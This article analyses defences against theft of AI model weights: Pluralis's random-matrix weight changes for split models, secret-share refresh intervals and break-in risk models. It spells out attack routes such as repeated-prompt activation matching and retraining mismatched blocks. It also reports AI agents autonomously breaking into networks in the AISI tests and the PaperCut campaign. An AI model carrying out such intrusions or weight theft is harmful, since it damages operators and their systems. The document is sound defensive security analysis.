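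## Changing the weights of a split model over time (2026)

Splitting a model's layers into blocks on different machines avoids the delays of running it on secret shares, but on an open network an attacker who keeps rejoining under new names can eventually copy every block. Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research adapt share refresh to this arrangement. Neighbouring machines repeatedly change their weights together so that the model's answers stay the same, but blocks copied at different times no longer work together.

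Long and colleagues have an economic motive, because volunteers who train a model together can share the income from it only if none of them can run the whole model elsewhere. The method appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025, and the current version of the paper dates from May 2026.

### A random matrix and its inverse

Each block passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. In the simplest case, the last step of one block and the first step of the next each multiply a list by a matrix, which is a table of weights. Multiplying the list (1, 2) by a matrix with two rows means adding the first row to twice the second.

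Suppose the last matrix of block 1 has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the first matrix of block 2 has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). This time the arithmetic is ordinary, not modulo 17. Block 1 turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), and block 2 turns that into (6, 5).

To change the weights, the machine with block 1 draws a random invertible matrix M and sends M and its inverse to the machine with block 2. The first machine multiplies its last matrix by M. The second multiplies the inverse of M by its first matrix. Both machines then discard M. The table shows two such changes, with each matrix written as its two rows.

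| Step | Random matrix M | Last matrix of block 1 | First matrix of block 2 | Activations between the blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1), (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (6, 5) |
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 1) | (2, 1), (3, 2) | (2, 0), (−2, 1) | (8, 5) | (6, 5) |
| 2 | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 3), (3, 5) | (4, −1), (−2, 1) | (8, 13) | (6, 5) |

Blocks from the same step always give (6, 5), because M and its inverse cancel. A thief who combines block 1 from step 0 with block 2 from step 2 gets (8, −1). To get (6, 5) from these blocks, the thief would have to insert between them the product of both random matrices, whose rows are (2, 3) and (1, 2). Someone who held block 2 at step 2 helped apply the second random matrix and so knows it, but doesn't know the first.

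If the thefts are only one step apart, the thief knows the one matrix that separates them and can convert one block to fit the other. Long and colleagues therefore make every newcomer wait two steps before taking part, which takes one minute with a change every 30 seconds.

### Skip connections and normalisation

Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to a copy of its input, which a "skip connection" carries past the calculation. After the weights change, activations enter a block in one form and leave in another, so the skip connection can no longer pass the copy through unaltered. Long and colleagues add a matrix to the skip connection. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, and then absorbs the random matrices from both sides.

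In their analysis, this also makes theft harder. Without skip connections, a thief could combine a block's first matrix from one time with its last matrix from another, because each depends on only one neighbour. The skip matrix depends on both neighbours.

Transformers also rescale their activations. Llama models, for example, use RMSNorm, which divides each list by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. A random matrix can change that size, so the layer needs another extra matrix to undo the accumulated changes when it computes the root mean square. This matrix starts as a random rotation, which does not affect the size but keeps the matrix from revealing the changes combined into it.

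### Rounding errors and running costs

The changes cancel exactly in theory, but computers round their results, and the errors accumulate. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers the models eventually became unusable.

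They fix this by keeping a high-precision copy of each block on disk, applying every change to that copy, and loading a newly rounded version into the accelerator. The drift was then negligible at every precision they tested. A 64-bit copy takes up four times as much space as 16-bit weights.

Long and colleagues prefer random matrices that are orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect a list without changing its length. With these, their bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of changes, but with matrices that stretch some directions more than others, it grows exponentially. For orthogonal matrices and a 64-bit copy, the bound is about one part in a million after 10,000 changes, which take only three and a half days at one change every 30 seconds. By the same formula, the bound after a year would be about one part in ten thousand, which should still be tolerable, though the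 tests did not run that long.

For the Llama model, changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to response times, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to accelerator memory. The added traffic is low because the machines send only the random matrices. Each contains 4.2 million numbers, half the number of activations in one of the test batches. By contrast, refreshing secret shares with full updates requires sending at least one number for every few weights. Long and colleagues simulated the network on one machine, so real delays may differ.

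The method also works during training, with some restrictions. Orthogonal matrices barely changed the final validation loss (the prediction error on text held back from training) for three sizes of GPT-2. The smallest model's loss was 3.27 with these matrices and 3.28 without changes. Matrices that stretched or shrank the activations by up to about 10% raised it to 3.66. Long and colleagues used the Muon optimiser because the more common Adam stores averages of squared gradients. Squaring removes the gradients' signs, so the machines cannot convert these averages when the weights change.

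### The chance of collecting a matching set

Let q be the fraction of machines an attacker controls, R the number of copies of each block, S the number of blocks and T the number of steps. If the weights never change, the attacker's chance of collecting the whole model is roughly (qRT)^S, as in the earlier estimate.

With the changes, Long and colleagues argue that the attacker must hold every block within three consecutive steps, because the thief can convert blocks from the first and third steps to match the second. The chance of holding a particular block in those three steps is about 3qR, and the chance of holding all of them is (3qR)^S. There are T − 2 such periods, so the overall chance is about

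(T − 2)(3qR)^S.

Suppose the attacker controls one machine in a thousand, and there are ten copies, eight blocks and 10,000 steps. The first formula gives 100⁸, which is too large to be a probability and means only that success is almost certain. The second gives 9,998 × 0.03⁸, or about 7 in a billion. With a change every 30 seconds for a year, the chance would still be about 7 in ten million.

The result is sensitive to q and R. With 40 copies instead of ten, the chance over 10,000 steps rises to about one in 2,300. With ten copies and an attacker who controls one machine in a hundred, the approximation is poor, and the paper's exact formula gives 19%. Long and colleagues recommend keeping 3qR below about 0.2.

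### Comparing two copies of the same block

The calculation assumes that an attacker can convert weights only between consecutive steps. But the paper's equations allow another method once training has ended and only the random matrices change the weights.

An attacker who holds block 1 at steps 0 and 2 has both versions of its last matrix. Multiplying the inverse of the old version by the new one gives the product of the two random matrices, with rows (2, 3) and (1, 2), even though the attacker has seen neither of them.

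This helps an attacker assemble a longer chain. Suppose the attacker holds blocks 1 and 2 together on Monday, and blocks 2 and 3 together on Friday. By comparing the two copies of block 2, they can work out how the weights at both its boundaries changed during the week, and then convert Monday's block 1 to fit Friday's blocks. They therefore need to hold each pair of neighbouring blocks together at some point, but don't need to hold all the blocks at once.

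Long and colleagues give the formula ((T − 2)(3qR)²)^(S−1) for this easier condition, but apply it only to models without skip connections. They describe the resulting risk as relatively high in practical settings. In the example with eight blocks, the exact version gives a risk of 99.9% instead of 7 in a billion.

Both figures are for a network that reassigns machines at random at every step. Long and colleagues suggest instead that machines keep their blocks and that vacant places go first to the machines that have waited longest. This would give an attacker fewer chances to obtain neighbouring blocks. But a machine that stays on block 2 learns every random matrix used at the block's two boundaries, so it does not need to compare old copies.

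### Matching activations

An attacker can also find the missing matrix from activations. If the same input passes through the model at two different times, the activations at a boundary differ only by the random matrices applied in between. In the example, the input (1, 2) produces (3, 2) between the blocks at step 0 and (8, 13) at step 2. With enough such pairs, the attacker can solve for the matrix that connects them. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose activations are lists of 2,048 numbers, this requires at least 2,048 independent pairs.

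Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would make stealing the model cheap compared with training it, but they consider the attack impractical because inputs vary and the network sends them to different copies at random. An attacker who also controls an earlier block at both times could force a match by sending false activations, but Long and colleagues expect statistical checks to expose this.

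An attacker who is also a paying customer, however, can send the same prompts at both times. With ten copies of each block, one prompt in a hundred would pass through the attacker's machine both times, and a prompt of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand pairs. Nothing in the activations would look false. The attacker would have to recognise their own prompts among other traffic, but they would know each prompt's length and when it was sent. This could be the most serious weakness of the method, because the attacker would not need to hold neighbouring blocks at the same time.

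### Repairing mismatched blocks by training

A thief with blocks from different times could also train them until they work together. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with a mismatch between every pair of layers. The combined model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a new model to the same level, and reaching 17 took at least 80%.

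This is good evidence that the scheme resists ordinary fine-tuning, but a better-designed attack might need much less compute. The combined model lacks only one matrix at each of its 15 boundaries. Together these matrices contain about 63 million numbers, while the model has over a billion weights. A thief could freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing matrices, restricting them to rotations and reflections. Long and colleagues do not report testing this attack.

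They also judge success by whether theft is affordable. In their view, even an attack that took only 10% of the original computing would be too expensive for most individuals and small groups. That may be enough protection for a volunteer network, but a state or a rival company could afford such an attack.

### Evidence from related methods

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the method. The closest evidence comes from attacks on other ways of disguising weights.

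Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, studied models that run on customers' devices. On these devices, a trusted execution environment disguises the weights, sends the heavy multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor, and corrects the results. Several published schemes reorder or rescale the columns of each matrix, or add masks that take little computation to remove. Their attack recovered models that performed nearly as well as the originals, even though the schemes changed their disguises regularly. The changes helped the attack, which combined several disguised versions of the same weights.

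These results do not carry over directly. The attackers started from the public model that the owner had fine-tuned, and a thief would have no such model if the network had trained its own from scratch. The random matrices of Long and colleagues also mix all the columns. Zhou and colleagues found that against new disguises that mix columns and rows, their attack did only about as well, on average, as a thief who can only query the model. However, they did not adapt the attack to the new disguises, and they do not claim that these disguises are secure in general.

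*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack on systems that reveal activations in shuffled order. The attacker aligns the activations from different queries, then solves linear equations for each layer's weights. The recovered weights are also shuffled, but the stolen model works just as well as the original. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to the largest rank (number of independent rows) of any weight matrix, which is far smaller than the number of weights in that matrix. Long and colleagues use a different disguise, but the result is still a reason to take the risk from repeated prompts seriously.

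### How the protection differs from secret sharing

Each host here can read and use its own part of the weights, unlike a server that holds a Shamir share. If three hosts each hold a third of the layers, an attacker who breaks into one gets those layers and can try to train the rest.

The random matrices also leave some information about the original weights exposed. An orthogonal matrix does not change a weight matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches lists of numbers in different directions. Long and colleagues argue that this does not help a thief. They base this on the attacks they have tried and on the assumptions that most participants are honest, that the attacker controls a small fraction of the machines, and that the network can check that everyone does their assigned work. They did not study side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing.

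Erasing old weights matters as much as erasing old secret shares. If two neighbouring hosts keep snapshots from the same step, an intruder can break into them months apart and still obtain blocks that work together.

An owner with three data centres could prevent strangers from joining, but would be more exposed to the repeated-prompt attack because, with only one copy of each block, every prompt passes through every host. An intruder could record activations leaving the first host in March, then send the same prompts after breaking into the second in November. In the worst case, three break-ins at different times would give the intruder the whole model. If the weights were instead stored as secret shares and refreshed between those break-ins, the stolen shares would reveal nothing.

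Pluralis has tested volunteer training on a much larger scale than it has tested changing the weights. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report training a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines. They divided the model into seven blocks, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, so a thief who kept rejoining might not have stood out. The run probably did not use the random matrices, since the paper mentions them as an extension and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* does not list the method among the research behind the system. Services hosted by Pluralis also saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume. Anyone who obtains checkpoints of all seven blocks from the same moment has the complete model, even if the volunteers' machines change their weights afterwards.

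## How often the shares would need refreshing

The refresh intervals mentioned so far range from 30 seconds, for Long and colleagues' changing weights, to five years, for Geihs and Buchmann's simulated archive. Both were chosen for tests. To derive an interval, an operator has to start with how quickly an attacker can compromise servers.

Falk and colleagues give a simple rule. If the attacker compromises one server every τ days, the first and (t + 1)th compromises are tτ days apart, so an epoch shorter than that never contains t + 1 of them. With three servers, t = 1 and τ = 60, the servers must refresh at least every 60 days. With five servers and t = 2, they can wait 120 days, provided that having more servers doesn't speed up the attacker.

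Falk and colleagues use this rule to defend their robust scheme, which tolerates few break-ins but needs little traffic per refresh. They show that it needs less traffic over time than older schemes if the network is large enough, but the required size can be very large. In the earlier example with 10,000 servers, each server sends 528 messages per refresh and must refresh every 10τ days, which averages about 53 messages per τ days. The 1995 scheme sends 9,999 messages per refresh but can wait 4,999τ days between refreshes, so it averages two messages per τ days. If the 528 messages and the tolerated share of rows stay the same, the newer scheme sends fewer messages over time only above about seven million servers.

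### Break-ins at random times

Real break-ins happen at irregular times, so two may occur close together by chance. The model below uses assumed rates to estimate how likely that is. It is an illustration, not a published result.

Three servers hold shares with t = 1, so a thief needs two shares from the same epoch. Each server suffers λ break-ins a year on average, independently of the others. The operator removes each intruder at once, but the intruder has already copied the share. All the intruders work for the same thief. The servers refresh every T years and stay in service for L years.

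If λT is small, it is roughly the chance that a particular server falls in a particular epoch. The chance that a particular pair of servers falls in that epoch is about (λT)². There are three pairs and L/T epochs, so the risk over the whole service life is about

3 × (λT)² × L/T = 3λ²LT.

If each server is broken into once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), the risk over three years that at least two are broken into within the same refresh period is about 4% with weekly refreshes and 0.6% with daily ones. Without refreshes, the break-ins can happen at any time in the three years. Each server has a 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, chance of being broken into in that time, and the chance that at least two are is 87%.

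Halving the refresh interval T halves the risk, and halving the break-in rate λ cuts it to a quarter. Preventing half of the break-ins therefore reduces the risk as much as refreshing four times as often.

For five servers with t = 2, the same reasoning gives 10λ³LT². With weekly refreshes the risk is 0.14%, lower than for three servers with daily refreshes. Without refreshes the risk is 92%, higher than for three servers. Each server is more likely than not to be compromised within three years, so at least three of the five probably will be.

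The weakest assumption is that break-ins are independent and spread evenly over the years. A spy service that wants one model will attack all its servers in the same few months. Suppose such a campaign lasts three months and breaks into each of three servers once a month on average. The thief then has a 78% chance of success with weekly refreshes, 25% with daily ones and 1.2% with hourly ones. A refresh interval that seems safe when break-ins are occasional may be far too long during a campaign.

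### Intruders who stay

The model also assumes that the operator removes intruders at once. If an intruder stays for a time d, the server counts as compromised from the break-in until the first refresh after the intruder has gone. That takes d + T/2 on average, compared with T/2 for an intruder who leaves at once. The risk grows in the same proportion, to about

3λ²L(T + 2d).

Shortening T does little once it is well below 2d.

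The best evidence on d comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for customers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the category closest to weight theft, the median was 122 days. The table applies both medians to the three servers, with λ = 0.5 and L = 3. It uses the model without the small-risk approximation, which would overstate the larger figures.

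| Refresh interval | Intruders removed at once | Intruders stay 14 days | Intruders stay 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Monthly | 16% | 27% | 64% |
| Weekly | 4% | 18% | 61% |
| Daily | 0.6% | 15% | 61% |
| Hourly | 0.03% | 15% | 61% |

If intruders stay for four months, even hourly refreshes leave most of the risk in place and are hardly better than monthly ones. The first column applies again if every refresh begins with a restart that removes the intruder, because no break-in then lasts beyond the epoch in which it began. The operator must also close the hole the intruder came through, or the intruder will return after the restart.

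The true d may well exceed these figures. The formula depends on the mean, and a few very long intrusions can pull the mean far above the median. Mandiant's cases also exclude intruders whom nobody ever found. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network appliances. Kutscher adds that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots.

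Long intrusions also make it hard to find out afterwards whether the secret is safe. Mandiant warns that organisations which keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot tell how a long-term intruder got in. An operator who refreshes weekly and finds a 393-day-old intruder on server 1 would need logs from all 57 or so epochs to rule out an intruder on server 2 or 3 during any of them.

An intruder can also remain in a system after being detected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* reports a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents worked on their own after the initial break-in. According to an analysis by Symantec, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but began to respond only 19 hours later and needed another nine hours to contain it. In the risk model, d is the full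 28 hours.

An operator who notices a break-in can refresh the shares without waiting for the next scheduled refresh. Suppose the operator removes every intruder after 28 hours and immediately starts a refresh that takes 3.7 hours, the time calculated earlier for Mistral Large 4 at 10 Gbit/s. The risk over three years is then about 1.6%, even without scheduled refreshes. With weekly refreshes but no response to break-ins, the risk is about 6%. Scheduled refreshes are needed for break-ins that nobody notices, such as when an intruder copies a share, deletes the traces and leaves.

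The duration of a refresh sets another limit. An intruder who is present during a refresh counts in both epochs, so a refresh of length r adds 2r to T, just as a stay of length d adds 2d. With r = 3.7 hours, daily refreshes give a risk of 0.8% instead of 0.6%, and hourly refreshes are impossible.

### One flaw that opens every server

A thief may compromise all the servers at once by exploiting a flaw in software they all run or by bribing an administrator who has access to all of them. If this happens at a rate of β per year, it adds a risk of about βL, whatever the refresh interval.

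With β = 0.02, or once in fifty years, the added risk over three years is 6%. The total is then about 10% with weekly refreshes, 6.4% with daily ones and 5.8% with hourly ones. The two kinds of risk are equal when

T + 2d = β/(3λ²).

If λ = 0.5 and intruders are removed immediately, that interval is about ten days. At shorter intervals, the operator gains more from making the servers less alike than from refreshing more often. If λ = 0.1, the interval is eight months, so an operator whose servers are rarely compromised has little reason to refresh every week.

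A campaign in the summer of 2026 showed how quickly an attacker can exploit a flaw shared by many systems. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe how one person directed a few hundred AI agents at PaperCut, which is print management software. When the main attack began, 11 organisations were compromised in 26 seconds. Ezra and Zhang write for an investment firm and rely on an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* gives GreyNoise's totals as at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. It adds that the attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 identified organisations, and that a web firewall stopped at least one attempt.

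These organisations had only a piece of software in common, so three separately managed data centres would have been no safer if all of them had exposed it to the internet. No refresh schedule can keep up with such an attack, because a full refresh of Large 4 takes over five minutes even at 400 Gbit/s.

Systems that look different can share a flaw in the software they depend on. Ezra and Zhang report two critical bugs in October 2026 in PHP, the programming language behind 70% of websites. Sites with different owners, designs and hosting companies were all potentially vulnerable. Share servers could likewise run different operating systems and still depend on the same cryptographic library, accelerator driver or MPC program.

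Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 212 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in programs that run AI models, such as vLLM and Ollama. Nearly a quarter involved either interfaces that don't check who is calling or ways to make a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. Such flaws can let an attacker extract a model's saved weights. However, researchers have confirmed attacks on only a few of the flaws in AI software.

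Shared management is just as dangerous as shared software. Many servers are virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical computer. Mandiant has seen attackers clone virtual disks from the underlying storage without logging in to the servers. If one hypervisor or management system controls all three share servers, an intruder who takes it over can copy all the shares in one epoch.

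### Faster attacks and AI attackers

Both λ and β are likely to change over the life of a model. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That was still only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, because disclosures had also increased.

The time to exploit a new flaw has shrunk too. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports on data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploitation in Mandiant's 2025 data at minus seven days, which means attackers typically started before a patch existed. An operator who patches, restarts and refreshes the servers in one weekly maintenance window will often patch after exploitation has begun, and the refresh does not fix a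 flaw that remains on all three servers.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's hardest test so far of whether AI models can break into a network without human help. The test uses a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for a single run.

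If each share server sat in a network of this kind and an attacker took them one after another, τ would be 15.4 hours, and three servers with t = 1 would have to refresh more than once every 15.4 hours. But an attacker could make two runs at the same time for $336, and they might finish within hours of each other. The attacker could also keep access to the first server compromised and wait for the second, then read both shares in the same epoch. Falk and colleagues' rule gives no protection against an attacker who can work on all the servers in parallel.

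The test is also relevant to β. The models' task was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research domain, a group of machines under common administration. An intruder with that control could read every share held in the domain, so the servers need separate administration as well as separate buildings.

Real networks may be harder targets than the simulated one. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. According to Help Net Security, AISI also turned off a Windows protection because it didn't work in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the network's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened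 organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum and sees no evidence that progress will slow down.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two later models exceeded both trends. An operator should therefore expect λ to change, although longer tasks don't translate directly into more break-ins, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws.

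Suppose λ is 0.5 in the first year and doubles in each of the next two. With weekly refreshes, the risk over three years is 25%, compared with 4% if λ stayed at 0.5. Daily refreshes would bring it back to 4%. To hold the risk steady from year to year, the operator has to cut the interval to a quarter each time λ doubles, from a week to 42 hours and then to about ten hours. It therefore makes sense to build a system that can refresh much more often than it needs to at first.

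### Why nobody has measured the rate

Nobody has measured λ for servers that hold shares of a large model, and anyone is unlikely to do so soon. As far as published work shows, MPC systems run only models that are small by current standards, so there are no such servers to observe. Owners of ordinary weight servers know about some of their own break-ins but have good reason not to disclose them.

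Mandiant's figures can't provide the missing break-in rate because they cover only organisations that had a break-in and called for help. Calculating a rate would also require the number of similar servers that had no break-in, and how long each had been running.

RAND relied on judgement for the same reason. Its researchers asked 32 experts how feasible different attacks on model weights would be for different kinds of attackers. The published scores are rough averages of the answers, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND also counts one known leak of a leading model's weights, or arguably two, which is too few to estimate a rate.

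An operator's own records put only a loose limit on λ for the first few years. If three servers run for a year without a break-in, λ could still be as high as about 1 at the usual 95% confidence level, which is twice the rate assumed above and would make the risk four times as high. After three years without a break-in, the upper limit falls to 0.33, but by then the model is probably near the end of its service. The records also omit any break-ins that nobody noticed.

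The value of 0.5 for λ is therefore an assumption, and an operator should try several. Over three years of weekly refreshes, with intruders removed at once, the risk is about 0.2% if λ is 0.1 and about 15% if λ is 1. The comparison between intervals is more reliable than any single figure, because daily refreshes carry roughly a seventh of the risk of weekly ones at any small λ.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

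In the model so far, an intruder copies a share the moment they break in. That is realistic for a 32-byte key, but a share of Large 4 takes up 8.4 TB. If the operator limits how fast data can leave each server, copying the share takes 19 hours at 1 Gbit/s, 7.8 days at 100 Mbit/s and 78 days at 10 Mbit/s. The intruder has to stay for at least that long, which gives the operator more time to notice.

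In Mandiant's data, a typical intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, which is long enough to copy a whole share at 100 Mbit/s. At 10 Mbit/s, copying a share takes 78 days, which is too long for a typical intruder but shorter than the median of 122 days that espionage goes unnoticed.

Refresh and traffic limits work well together against a thief who holds one server at a time, because the thief has to copy the same part of two shares within one epoch. With a limit of 100 Mbit/s and weekly refreshes, a thief who spends half a week on each server gets 45% of the weights. With daily refreshes, half a day on each server yields 6.4%. The thief keeps these weights after the refresh and can come back for the rest, but collecting the whole model would take 16 epochs instead of one, with access to two servers in each.

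A thief who controls two servers at the same time can get around much of the limit. They can send one server's share to the other over the fast link used for MPC, combine the two shares there, and export only the reconstructed weights. At 16 bits per weight, these take up 2.1 TB, a quarter of the size of one share, and exporting them at 100 Mbit/s takes under two days. Rounding them to 4 bits per weight, which often reduces a model's quality only slightly, cuts this to less than 12 hours. The operator should therefore base the limit on the size of the compressed model rather than the size of a share.

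The limit can be very tight where only text has to leave. A service that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends its customers about 40 kB of text a second, or 0.3 Mbit/s. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s, the 4-bit model would take 49 days to export. RAND makes the related point that most uses of a model don't require free read access to its weights, so owners can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying.

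The links between the share servers are harder to restrict. In a refresh with full updates, each of three servers sends 16.8 TB, as much as two complete shares, so an alarm based on volume alone would go off at every refresh. If the servers only store the model, refreshing with seeds avoids this, and the operator can limit all the links. But a stolen seed or the key to an encrypted share is small enough to pass through any limit.

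The device that enforces the limit must also be out of the intruder's reach, because anyone who controls it can lift the limit. Routers and VPN gateways are natural places to enforce the limit, but Kutscher reports that espionage groups target such devices because they usually lack security monitoring.

### Refresh in digital wallets

Companies that protect cryptocurrency keys already use share refresh in their products. Silence Laboratories' *Key Refresh* describes a refresh function for developers building wallets in which a phone app and a server hold shares of a signing key. It doesn't recommend an interval. Developers choose when their program calls the function, which could be every day, after each login or never.

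It warns that an interrupted refresh could leave one party without a usable share, and provides a "reconcile" protocol as a fallback. A refresh of model weights has to rewrite terabytes, so it takes much longer and has more chances to fail. An operator who refreshes daily for three years runs 1,095 refreshes, and at least one would probably be interrupted even at a failure rate of one in a thousand.

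Even if a wallet company did publish its refresh interval, operators of model servers could not simply adopt it. A wallet developer mainly has to consider when the phone is online, not the resources a refresh uses. A phone and a server also have different hardware, software and administrators, which keeps β low. Servers that run a large model together tend to be alike.

Someone who suspects that a thief has collected enough shares of a cryptocurrency signing key can move the money to a new key, if the thief hasn't already taken the money, but a model's owner can't make stolen weights useless. Spending stolen cryptocurrency also leaves a public record on the blockchain, while running a stolen model on private machines may leave no sign, so the model's owner may never learn that the refresh interval was too long.
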